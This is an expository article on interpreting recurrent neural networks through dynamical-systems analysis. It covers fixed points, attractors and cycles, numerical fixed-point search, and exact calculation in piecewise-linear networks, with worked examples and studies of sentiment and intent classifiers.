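# Interpreting recurrent neural networks through dynamical-systems analysis, and why analysable architectures matter

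## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and the case for analysable ones

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new internal state from its previous state and the current input. The state is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. Engineers use recurrent networks for speech, text, forecasting and control, and neuroscientists fit them to recordings of brain activity.

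In mathematics, any rule that turns the present state of a system into its next state is a dynamical system. A trained recurrent network is one, so we can ask what a physicist would ask about a pendulum, such as where it comes to rest, whether it oscillates, and how hard a push it takes to change its behaviour. For most recurrent networks, researchers have to search for the answers numerically and cannot be sure they have found them all. They can calculate the answers exactly from the weights for some designs, especially networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Several researchers argue that being able to do this is a good reason to choose such analysable architectures when the aim is to understand a network as well as to use it.

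### States, fixed points and stability

Written out, the update is

z(t+1) = F(z(t), s(t)),

where z(t) is the state at step t, s(t) is the input and F is the function that the weights define. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural model families, define a state as the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next without any need for the earlier history. A network of two units with activities 0.3 and −1.2 is in the state (0.3, −1.2), which is a point in a plane. That plane is the network's state space; with M units it has M dimensions. A trajectory is the sequence of points that the network visits from a given start.

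The input might be a word, a sensor reading or a brief pulse from an experimenter. While the input keeps changing, so does the map from one state to the next, which makes it hard to say where the network "comes to rest". The definitions below therefore hold the input constant, often at zero.

The simplest case has one unit and a straight-line update:

z(t+1) = a z(t) + h.

A fixed point is a state p that the update maps to itself, so p = a p + h, which gives p = h/(1 − a) as long as a is not 1. Subtracting the equation for p from the update gives z(t+1) − p = a (z(t) − p). Each step therefore multiplies the difference between the state and the fixed point by a, and t steps multiply it by a to the power t. If the absolute value of a is below 1, the fixed point is stable, meaning that the network returns to it after a small disturbance. If it is above 1, the network moves away and the fixed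 point is unstable. For example, with a = 0.5 and h = 1 the fixed point is 2, and a network that starts at 10 moves towards it through 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. With a = 2 and h = −2 the fixed point is again 2, but a network that starts at 2.1 moves away through 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and so on. When a is negative, the state also switches from one side of p to the other at each step.

If a is exactly −1, the hopping never shrinks. For example, the update z(t+1) = 3 − z(t) sends 1 to 2 and 2 back to 1. These two states form a 2-cycle. In general, a k-cycle is a set of k distinct states that the update visits in turn and then repeats. Each state in a k-cycle is a fixed point of the update applied k times, so the tools for fixed points also apply to cycles.

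With more than one unit, the Jacobian takes the place of a. It is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, so its entries give how much each unit's next activity changes when any unit's current activity changes slightly. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the update stretches or shrinks small displacements along particular directions. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation.) *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) states that, for discrete steps, an eigenvalue of magnitude below 1 means attraction along its direction and one of magnitude above 1 means repulsion. Textbooks on differential equations use the sign of the eigenvalue's real part instead, because there the matrix describes a rate of change rather than the next state.

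Suppose a network has two units that don't affect each other, one halving its activity at each step and the other doubling it. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 2, and the fixed point (0, 0) is a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along the other. A network that starts at (8, 0) converges to the fixed point. One that starts at (8, 0.01) approaches for about five steps, to within roughly 0.4, and then moves away along the second axis, passing 10 by step ten. Although a network hardly ever stays at a saddle, saddles matter because they redirect trajectories that pass near them.

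Most updates are nonlinear, so the Jacobian varies from state to state. Close to a fixed point, however, the Hartman–Grobman theorem lets one treat a nonlinear system as if it were the linear system with the same Jacobian at that point, unless an eigenvalue lies exactly on the boundary between attraction and repulsion. *Position*, a paper on time-series modelling (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), uses the theorem for this purpose.

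### Attractors, basins and chaos

A linear network has a narrow repertoire. It cannot produce isolated self-sustaining oscillations, chaos, or several separate resting states side by side, as Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, point out. A little nonlinearity changes this. Consider a memory for one bit:

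z(t+1) = clip(2 z(t) + s(t)),

where clip cuts off everything above 1 and below −1. Two ReLUs are enough to build it, since clip(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1. Without input there are three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1. Around 0 the update doubles small distances, so 0 is unstable. At −1 and 1 the function is flat, and small disturbances vanish in a single step.

The states −1 and 1 are attractors. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach, and it can be a point, a cycle or something more complicated. Its basin of attraction contains all the starting states that lead to it. Here every positive start ends at 1 and every negative start at −1, so the boundary between the two basins is the unstable fixed point at 0. To flip the bit, an input has to push the state across this boundary. A single pulse s that arrives while the network rests at −1 moves the state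 to clip(s − 2). A pulse of 1.9 moves it to −0.1, and it then returns to −1, while a pulse of 2.1 moves it to 0.1, and it then continues to 1.

In higher dimensions, the boundary between basins is typically the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of states that converge to that saddle. Durstewitz and colleagues show this in a model of a single nerve cell that has two attractors for the same parameters, a constant state and a repeating cycle of activity. They trained an almost-linear RNN (AL-RNN), which has ReLUs on only a few units, on trajectories from both basins. When they added noise to the cell model and the trained network, both eventually crossed the boundary into the cycle's basin.

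A chaotic trajectory stays within bounds but never repeats, and two trajectories that start almost together soon become unrelated. The tent map is a standard example: double z if it is below one half, otherwise take 2 − 2z. Starts at 0.3 and 0.301 lie 0.001 apart, and the gap doubles at every step until it reaches 0.128 after seven. The average exponential rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, which for this map is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A bounded system is chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent is positive. Chaos limits step-by-step prediction, and a better model does not remove the limit, because any small error in the starting state grows at the same rate.

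### What an audit would ask

Someone who has to vouch for a trained recurrent network would want to know:

- which states, cycles or chaotic sets it can settle in;
- what input or disturbance moves it from one to another;
- whether its activity can grow without limit;
- what it does from starting states that nobody has tried.

As the previous paragraphs showed, the one-bit memory settles at −1 or 1, depending on the sign of its starting state. A pulse larger than 2 in the right direction flips it, and its state cannot leave the range from −1 to 1.

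The usual alternative to analysis is to test the network by running it from chosen starting states with chosen inputs and observing its behaviour. Testing finds common behaviour quickly but is poor at ruling out rare behaviour. Suppose a tester samples starting states at random, and one in a thousand of the possible states lies in the basin of an unwanted attractor. The probability that a thousand independent tests all miss the basin is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If the tester samples only from the range that occurred in training and the basin lies outside it, no number of tests will find it.

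Unlimited growth is an even clearer case, because a run that stays bounded for a million steps does not prove that a run from another start will stay bounded too. A theorem can prove this for every start. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, took a pretrained forecasting model with around ten thousand parameters and simplified it to two. The resulting model, DynaBase, continues a time series from a short stretch of it, called the context. The one-parameter version finds the context point c nearest to the current state z, looks up the point c′ that came right after c, and moves to c′ + α(z − c). The new state lies α times as far from c′ as the old one lay from c. If α is between 0 and 1, the distance to the nearest context point can never increase, so the model cannot diverge, wherever it starts.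 If α is above 1, most trajectories diverge, although some arrangements of context points keep them bounded, and Hemmer and colleagues show that chaos is possible in this range.

That proof takes two lines because the model is tiny. The question is how much of this still holds in networks large enough to be useful.

### The argument and its assumptions

Fixed points, cycles and the boundaries between basins of attraction shape what a recurrent network does in the long run. Analysable architectures matter because researchers can calculate these structures exactly, and so answer questions that they cannot answer by testing the network on samples.

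It is standard in dynamical systems theory that these structures organise long-run behaviour. Eisenmann and colleagues describe this in terms of attractors, which determine where trajectories end up, and stable manifolds of saddles, which separate the basins. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, add that unstable fixed points and saddles can shape trajectories far beyond their own neighbourhood. They also warn that a list of fixed points gives only local information and does not show how the network gets from the surroundings of one to those of another. Describing a network by its long-run behaviour assumes an input steady enough and a duration long enough for trajectories to approach their attractors. But Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, trained AL-RNNs on a range of sequence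 tasks and found that the mechanisms the networks used included transients that depend on memory. A transient is the part of a trajectory before it has settled, so a catalogue of resting states may reveal little about it.

Exact calculation is possible because a network built from ReLUs is piecewise-linear. Its state space divides into regions, and inside each region the update multiplies the state by a matrix F and adds a constant vector h. The fixed-point formula is the one for the single unit with matrices in place of numbers, p = (I − F)⁻¹h, where I is the identity matrix. The solution p is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region whose F and h produced it. In an early statement of the idea, *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, Durstewitz (2017) noted that a network of M units without external input has 2^M such equations, and judged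 it feasible to check them all for M below about 30, though 30 units already give more than a billion equations.

So the calculation requires a suitable design and either a small number of regions or a shortcut. Shortcuts exist for particular cases. For example, *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that when the connection matrix has a fixed low rank, the number of equations grows only polynomially with the number of units. Brenner and colleagues also require that the network does not diverge and that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of size exactly 1, a condition they expect almost always to hold in practice.

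Basin boundaries are harder to compute than fixed points. Eisenmann and colleagues start from the exact direction of the boundary at a saddle, but to follow it into neighbouring regions they sample points on it and run the network backwards, which assumes that each state has only one predecessor. Durstewitz and colleagues accordingly call the computation of many of the properties they care about "semi-analytical". The fixed points of a piecewise-linear network and their stability can be computed exactly, but calling the complete map of its state space "exact" somewhat overstates the precision.

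The conclusion that such knowledge answers what testing cannot assumes that the catalogue is complete, since knowing five of a network's attractors does not rule out a sixth. It also assumes that the auditor's question is about states. Whether a controller can get stuck in an oscillation is directly a question about states, but whether a network treats two groups of patients fairly can be made into one only after somebody has worked out what the states mean.

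### Who makes the argument, and about which networks

Most of the people who make this case work on dynamical systems reconstruction, which means training a model on measured time series so that it reproduces the long-term behaviour of the system that produced them. Much of the work comes from Daniel Durstewitz's group at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim and Heidelberg University, and from its collaborators. Tamura and Tanaka, in Japan, have also worked with the same networks. These researchers describe their goals as interpretability and mathematical tractability. The same mathematics can also be applied to auditing AI systems. They emphasize this use much less, although Eisenmann and colleagues mention explainable AI alongside science and medicine.

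Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of nerve cells at once, but *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a paper on evaluating models of such recordings, describes how difficult it is to work out from them what the cells compute. If a black-box model predicted the recordings well, researchers would still not understand the cells, and they would not understand the model either. For this reason, *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) presents the explicit computation of fixed points and cycles as crucial for scientific use. Medicine adds a more practical interest. Durstewitz and colleagues want models from which one can derive an intervention, and they observe that for a patient with a mental illness the long-term trend often matters more than tomorrow's mood. They say that many important reconstruction models are piecewise-linear because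 of this need for insight and control.

In all of this work, researchers calculate a network's fixed points to learn about the system it models, such as the brain, the climate or a patient. Even exact calculations are useful for this only to the extent that the network resembles that system. Reconstruction researchers therefore compare long simulated trajectories with the data, checking, for instance, whether both visit the same parts of state space equally often and whether their frequency spectra match. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* paper reports that the neuroscientists who build such models have not yet agreed on which test systems and criteria to use.

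The other use is to understand the network itself. An engineer who wants to know whether a trained controller can lock up is looking for a fixed point of the controller, so no second system is involved. Brenner and Koppe mostly work this way. They took the AL-RNN, which its inventors designed for reconstruction, trained it on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and asked which parts of each solution need nonlinearity. *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* provides a smaller example in its collection of very small trained networks for people to explain. One of its ReLU networks has ten parameters, reads two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 trials, and the challenge is to explain its accuracy from the weights.

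How a network was trained does not determine whether it is used as a model of a brain or studied in its own right. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, contrasts data-driven modelling, which fits a network to neural recordings, with task-driven modelling, which trains it to do what the animal does, such as reaching for a target. A task-driven network is trained without neural data, but it is still a model of a brain because researchers then compare its activity with the animal's. If the same network controlled a robot arm, it would be the object of study itself. Its fixed points would be the same in both cases, but a spurious one would mislead researchers about the brain in the first and could leave the arm stuck in the second.

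## Finding fixed points numerically in ordinary recurrent networks

Most recurrent networks use smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. In general, no formula gives the solutions of their fixed-point equation, z = F(z, s). Running the network forwards finds stable fixed points, because the state converges to them, and running it backwards finds those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, because a trajectory near a saddle eventually leaves it whether the network runs forwards or backwards. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) solved this by turning the search into a minimisation problem, and its method is now standard.

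### The method step by step

With the input held constant at s, define

q(z) = ½ ‖F(z, s) − z‖².

This is half the squared distance that the network moves in one step from z. It is never negative, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The procedure is then:

1. Fix the input. Zero is the usual choice if the inputs are brief pulses. If the network receives a constant instruction, keep that value, because the fixed points depend on it.
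2. Collect starting states, usually hundreds or thousands of states that the network visited while it was doing its task.
3. From each one, adjust the state so that q falls, until it stops falling.
4. Merge duplicates. Keep the states where q is zero to within numerical precision as fixed points, and those where q is merely small as slow points.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining state and find its eigenvalues.

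Minimising q is different from running the network. The one-bit memory z(t+1) = clip(2z) has an unstable fixed point at 0, so a network that starts at 0.4 moves away from it, through 0.8 to 1. But q equals ½z² for states between −0.5 and 0.5, so a minimisation that starts at 0.4 slides down to 0 and finds the unstable point. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, where F gives the rate of change and q is ½‖F‖². The idea is the same.)

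The minimisation can also stop where the network's state is still changing. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(z, s) − z), where J is the Jacobian. It vanishes at every fixed point, but it can also vanish elsewhere if J has an eigenvalue of 1. For example, the update z(t+1) = z(t) + z(t)² + a has a stable fixed point at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1 when a = −0.01. When a = 0.01 it has no fixed points, but q still has a minimum at 0, where the state moves by only 0.01 per step. Starting from −0.5, the state takes 27 steps to pass 0.5 and spends more than half of them within 0.1 of zero.

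Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost of a fixed point. They argue that slow points should be analysed in the same way as fixed points, because few realistic tasks need a memory that lasts for ever and because a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed point in a noisy network.

The eigenvalues show how long a disturbance to the network lasts. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ of magnitude below 1, a disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in τ = 1/|ln|λ|| steps. That is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. A network can therefore store information along directions with eigenvalues close to 1.

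### The 3-bit flip-flop

In the 3-bit flip-flop task, a network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input lines at random times. Each of its three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own line, regardless of the other two, so the network needs 2³ = 8 memory states. Three separate copies of the one-bit memory would solve the task, and together they would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 stable ones, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three.

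Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units without building in any such structure. They drove it through the transitions between memories, searched for fixed points from 600 states along these trajectories, and found 26 distinct ones. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and trajectories that started just beside them ended in the memories on either side. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, and a designer would have had no reason to include the extra ones.

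To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak studied the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. The trajectories came closer and closer to a saddle and then, once the pulse was strong enough, went on to the new memory. This is better evidence than a picture of the fixed points because it shows how the network responds when its input is changed.

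### Sentiment and the line attractor

Some tasks require a network to remember a quantity instead of a few bits. Consider two units, one that adds its input to its previous activity and one that halves its activity at each step. Without input, every state (c, 0) is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 across it. The line is called a line attractor because the network returns to it after a disturbance. The network stays wherever along the line its inputs have pushed it, so its position stores a running total of those inputs. If the first eigenvalue is 0.999 instead of 1, only (0, 0) is a true fixed point, but the network still retains 84 per cent of the total after 175 steps.

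Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this mechanism in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained a vanilla recurrent network and three gated ones (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN), whose learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and analysed the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset.

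The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three dimensions captured about 90 per cent of the variance in its state over 1,000 test reviews. When the input was cut off, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Minimising q from many starting states gave about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, spread along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the direction that the output layer uses to compute sentiment.

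At these points, nearly all eigenvalues were stable, and only a few had a magnitude close to 1. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

The linearised network also shows what a single word does. If B is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input, a word x pushes the state by Bx. After k more steps, the part of this push that belongs to eigenvalue λ is

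λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r,

where ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors. The product ℓ · Bx gives how much of the word the network will remember, and r is the direction in which the memory moves the state. For the slowest direction, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that this product had one sign for positive words and the other for negative words, and was close to zero for neutral ones. The vector r pointed along the line of near-fixed points. The network was, in effect, counting positive and negative words.

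At each step they linearised the network around the nearest fixed point and compared the predicted next state with the real one. The error was around 10 per cent, but they divided it by the length of the whole state rather than the length of the step, which makes the prediction look better than it is when the state moves slowly. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear model that they trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM, so linear dynamics can do most of the task even though the linearisation of this LSTM cannot replace it.

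A comparison with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, helps to show how much the counting mechanism explains. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and how many percentage points each network scored above or below it:

| Data | Bag of words (accuracy) | Vanilla | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | −0.4 | +2.3 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| IMDB | 88.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
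| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | −1.7 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

On IMDB the classifier beat all four networks, which leaves little for a subtler mechanism to explain. On Yelp the gated networks beat the classifier by about two points, and counting cannot explain that gap. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an additional mechanism handles phrases like "not bad", but they did not identify it. They found the line attractor in nearly every combination of architecture and data, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

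### Intent detection

Binary sentiment needs one running total, but in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied a task with more classes, sorting requests to a voice assistant by purpose, such as playing music or getting the weather. Their main dataset, SNIPS, has 14,484 requests in seven classes of almost equal size. From earlier work on text classification, they expected the states to fill N − 1 dimensions for N classes, or six for SNIPS, but many of their networks used fewer. With 20 units, for example, the GRU and the vanilla network needed four dimensions and the LSTM needed five.

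The states after the last word formed seven clear clusters, and each cluster lay in the direction that the output layer uses for its intent. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues then minimised q from more than 25,000 starting states, with zero input and a threshold of 10⁻⁸:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles, one unstable direction | Saddles, two or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
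| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that attractors can be interpreted as the centres of the regions that represent the intents. But none of the networks has seven attractors, one for each intent. If the list for the larger GRU is complete and its state always settles at one of the three attractors, then some intents must share an attractor, and the network could not distinguish them if it kept running after the last word. It doesn't have to, because the output layer reads the state immediately after that word. The fixed points may therefore explain less here than in the flip-flop, where the network has to hold its answer for an unknown time.

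A second dataset, ATIS, consists of airline enquiries, nearly three quarters of which have the same intent. A GRU reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on it but failed on several rare intents. Questions about meals, with six training examples, never formed a cluster, while questions about flight numbers formed one but the output weights pointed in the wrong direction. This diagnosis is arguably the paper's most useful result for anyone repairing a network, and it required only the final states, not the fixed points.

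### Tools and alternatives

*FixedPointFinder*, by Golub and Sussillo (2018), is a free toolbox that searches for fixed points and linearises the dynamics around them for networks built in TensorFlow or PyTorch. Both text studies cite it. It makes the standard method easier to apply but adds no guarantees.

Directional fibres, which Katz and Reggia introduced in 2017, make it possible to look for fixed points by following a curve instead of running many separate searches. For a chosen direction c, the method considers all states from which the network moves parallel to c, forwards or backwards. With M units this gives M − 1 equations for M unknowns, so the solutions normally form curves. Every fixed point lies on these curves, because zero movement counts as parallel to any direction. A computer can follow such a curve and record each point where the movement is zero. According to *Identifying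 Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, the method aims to solve the fixed-point equations globally. However, the solutions can consist of several disconnected curves, and following one does not lead to the others.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, changed the training instead. They wanted to solve two problems with the standard method: a list of fixed points does not specify which one to linearise around at a given state, and errors accumulate when one runs the linearised network forward. They therefore trained a recurrent network together with a linear model and a small auxiliary network. For each state, the auxiliary network proposes a point e, and the linear model takes its next step using the recurrent network's own Jacobian at e. The training loss has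 four terms:

- the recurrent network's error on the task;
- the linear model's error on the task;
- the distance that the recurrent network would move from e in one step, which pushes e towards a fixed point;
- the distance between the states of the two models.

On the flip-flop task, with a GRU of 100 units, the linear model ran through whole trials with much less error than the standard linearisation made when predicting one step at a time. But the joint training changed the solution. An ordinary GRU had stable fixed points at the eight memories and saddles between them, while the jointly trained one used eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of a trained ordinary GRU, the joint training moved it to the new solution. The method can therefore produce a network that is easier to explain,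 without necessarily explaining one already deployed.

The solution changed little in their other two experiments. In one, a network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, and it used a line attractor for each context, as ordinary networks do. In the other, they modelled recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through mazes, and a single linear system described all 108 kinds of reach.

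### Where the method breaks down

A numerical search never returns exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small q must be for a point to count as fixed. In one of Sussillo and Barak's networks, which had to average the last two input pulses, the search found two points with q around 10⁻²¹. They treated these as fixed points but noted that they might be ghosts, a distinction that makes no practical difference over the length of any trial.

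Looser thresholds matter more. The default in canns, another library with a fixed-point finder, is 10⁻¹². Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 10⁻⁸, as did Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, but the first group divided the squared movement by the number of units and the second divided it by two. For a network of 100 units, the first rule allows a movement of up to 0.001 per step and the second up to 0.00014. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, but in the jointly trained flip-flop network, relaxing the threshold revealed additional marginally stable points between the eight memories.

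Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, used a relative threshold. They trained memory networks whose connections imitated brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia, found about 1,000 candidate points for each of two delay periods, and kept the slowest 100. The average cutoffs were about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the remaining points, which they used to measure instability, was smaller in networks whose connections imitated a more differentiated brain. But those networks also tended to have lower cutoffs, so the points being compared were not equally close to being fixed.

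The method also does not show whether the list of fixed points is complete, although it is sometimes possible to prove that it is not. The state of a tanh network like Sussillo and Barak's always moves inwards when it is far from the origin. For such a system, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, as long as none of them is borderline. Three copies of the one-bit memory satisfy this rule, with 14 even and 13 odd. The search found 26 fixed points in the trained flip-flop network, 10 even and 16 odd, so it missed at least seven.

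The total number of fixed points must therefore be odd, including in GRUs with discrete steps. The list for the 10-unit GRU trained on SNIPS has 12 points, so either the search missed a fixed point or the list includes a slow point that is not fixed. But an odd total does not prove that a list is complete.

Minimising q does not find cycles. For example, the update z(t+1) = 3 − z(t) can alternate between 1 and 2, but q is ½(3 − 2z)², so every search ends at the fixed point 1.5. Finding a k-cycle would require minimising the distance between a state and the state k steps later, separately for every k, and this would still miss chaos.

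A fixed point can nevertheless reveal the frequency of an oscillation around it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. For each one, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop traced by the network's trajectory. It had two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of the corresponding eigenvalue closely matched the frequency, even though the trajectory stayed far from the fixed point. To find out why, they compared terms in the expansion of F and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 trajectories.

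Linearisation is not guaranteed to work this well elsewhere. It is accurate only near the fixed point, and in the LSTM its errors accumulated when it was used for longer. The Hartman–Grobman theorem also does not cover line attractors, because they depend on eigenvalues of magnitude 1. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead fits polynomial models on curved, low-dimensional surfaces that extend outwards from a steady state. These models capture the slowest nonlinear behaviour, but they still require finding a steady state first.

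### The case for a partial list

Defenders of the method can reply that it was never meant to find every fixed point. Sussillo and Barak's hypothesis concerns fixed and slow points near the trajectories a network typically follows, so they start their searches there. Smith and colleagues concede that the approach has no guarantees, but point to the many studies in which it has led to insights. They also report that borderline eigenvalues have not caused major problems in practice.

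The flip-flop example supports this reply. The search missed at least seven fixed points, but the saddles it found still explained how the network flips a bit. In the version with three separate memories, the fixed points with two unstable directions matter mainly when weak pulses arrive on two lines at once. If the points missed in the trained network are of this kind, they aren't needed to explain single flips.

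An auditor cannot find out what the network does when two weak pulses coincide. The search for fixed points starts from states reached in normal operation, so it can miss an unwanted attractor far from those states, for the same reason that ordinary testing can. Using more starting states makes this less likely, but ruling it out requires solving for all the fixed points, which is possible in piecewise-linear networks.

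## Exact fixed points and cycles in piecewise-linear networks

The standard network for calculating fixed points exactly is the piecewise-linear RNN (PLRNN), which Durstewitz developed to model recordings of nerve cells. Without external input, its update is

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W ReLU(z(t−1)) + h.

With M units, z and h are vectors of M numbers. The entries of the diagonal matrix A determine how much of its own activity each unit keeps from one step to the next. W contains the connections between units, and the ReLU acts on each unit separately. A constant input would change only h.

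### Linear regions and virtual fixed points

Call a unit on if its activity is positive, and off otherwise. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then ReLU(z) = Dz, and the update becomes

z(t) = (A + WD) z(t−1) + h.

The network as a whole is still nonlinear, because D changes whenever a unit switches on or off. But all states with the same units on share the same D and form a linear region. With two units, the regions are the four quadrants of the plane. The Jacobian is A + WD throughout a region, so a linearisation around a fixed point is exact up to the region's edge.

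Inserting this matrix into the fixed-point formula for linear updates gives one candidate per region:

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h.

The candidate is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region defined by D, meaning that the units with positive activity are exactly those switched on in D. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) calls any other solution a virtual fixed point and notes that most solutions are virtual in practice.

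The inverse does not exist if A + WD has an eigenvalue of 1. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* treats this as useful information, because the network then either has a continuous set of fixed points, such as a line attractor, or is at a bifurcation, where a small change in the weights qualitatively changes its behaviour.

### A network with one unit

A single unit is enough to show all of this:

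z(t) = 0.5 z(t−1) − 2 max(0, z(t−1)) + 1.

(The usual definition sets the diagonal of W to zero, which would leave a single unit without its ReLU. This example relaxes that rule, as Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, also do in their small examples.)

When the unit is off, the update is 0.5z + 1, which gives a candidate fixed point of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. But the unit is on at 2, so this fixed point is virtual. When the unit is on, the update is −1.5z + 1, which gives a candidate of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The unit is on at 0.4 because 0.4 is positive, so this fixed point is real. It is unstable because the slope, −1.5, has a magnitude above 1.

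The virtual fixed point still affects the network. While the unit is off, the state moves toward 2, halving the distance at each step, until it becomes positive and the other equation applies. For example, a network that starts at −14 moves through −6, −2 and 0 to 1.

From there the state moves through −0.5, 0.75, −0.125 and 0.9375, and it keeps alternating between negative and positive values. There is no stable fixed point, and the state seems to be approaching a 2-cycle.

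### Cycles

To find a k-cycle, call its states z₁, z₂, …, zₖ and let Gᵢ = A + WDᵢ be the matrix of the region that contains zᵢ. Applying the update repeatedly gives

z₂ = G₁z₁ + h

z₃ = G₂G₁z₁ + (G₂ + I)h

z₄ = G₃G₂G₁z₁ + (G₃G₂ + G₃ + I)h.

At each step, the next matrix multiplies everything so far, and another h joins the sum. After k steps the network is back at z₁, so

z₁ = (I − Gₖ⋯G₁)⁻¹ (I + Gₖ + GₖGₖ₋₁ + … + Gₖ⋯G₂) h.

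The second bracket has k terms. For k = 1 it contains only I, and the formula reduces to the one for fixed points. Running the network from z₁ gives the other states. Each of the k states must lie in the region assumed for it, or the cycle is virtual.

In the one-unit network, suppose that the unit is on at z₁ and off at z₂. Then G₁ = −1.5 and G₂ = 0.5, so

z₁ = (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.75) = 6/7,

and z₂ = −1.5 × 6/7 + 1 = −2/7. The signs are as assumed, so this 2-cycle is real. The eigenvalues of the product Gₖ⋯G₁ determine its stability. Here the product is −0.75, so a small disturbance shrinks to three quarters of its size every two steps, and the cycle is stable.

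The formula printed by Eisenmann and colleagues ends its sum one term early, leaving out the term that is just Gₖ. For this cycle, it would give 4/7 instead of 6/7. Their computed 2-cycles agree with solutions derived by hand, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. The corresponding formula in *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* includes all the terms.

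For this small network, one can also prove that the catalogue is complete. While the unit is off, the state climbs until it becomes positive, at which point it is at most 1. While the unit is on, the state's distance from 0.4 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so the unit must switch off again unless the state is exactly 0.4. The state then lands between −0.5 and 0, next between 0.75 and 1, and then between −0.5 and −0.125. From then on, the unit alternates between off and on, and every two steps bring the state closer to the 2-cycle. The state therefore approaches the 2-cycle from every starting point, unless it lands exactly on 0.4.

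### How many regions there are

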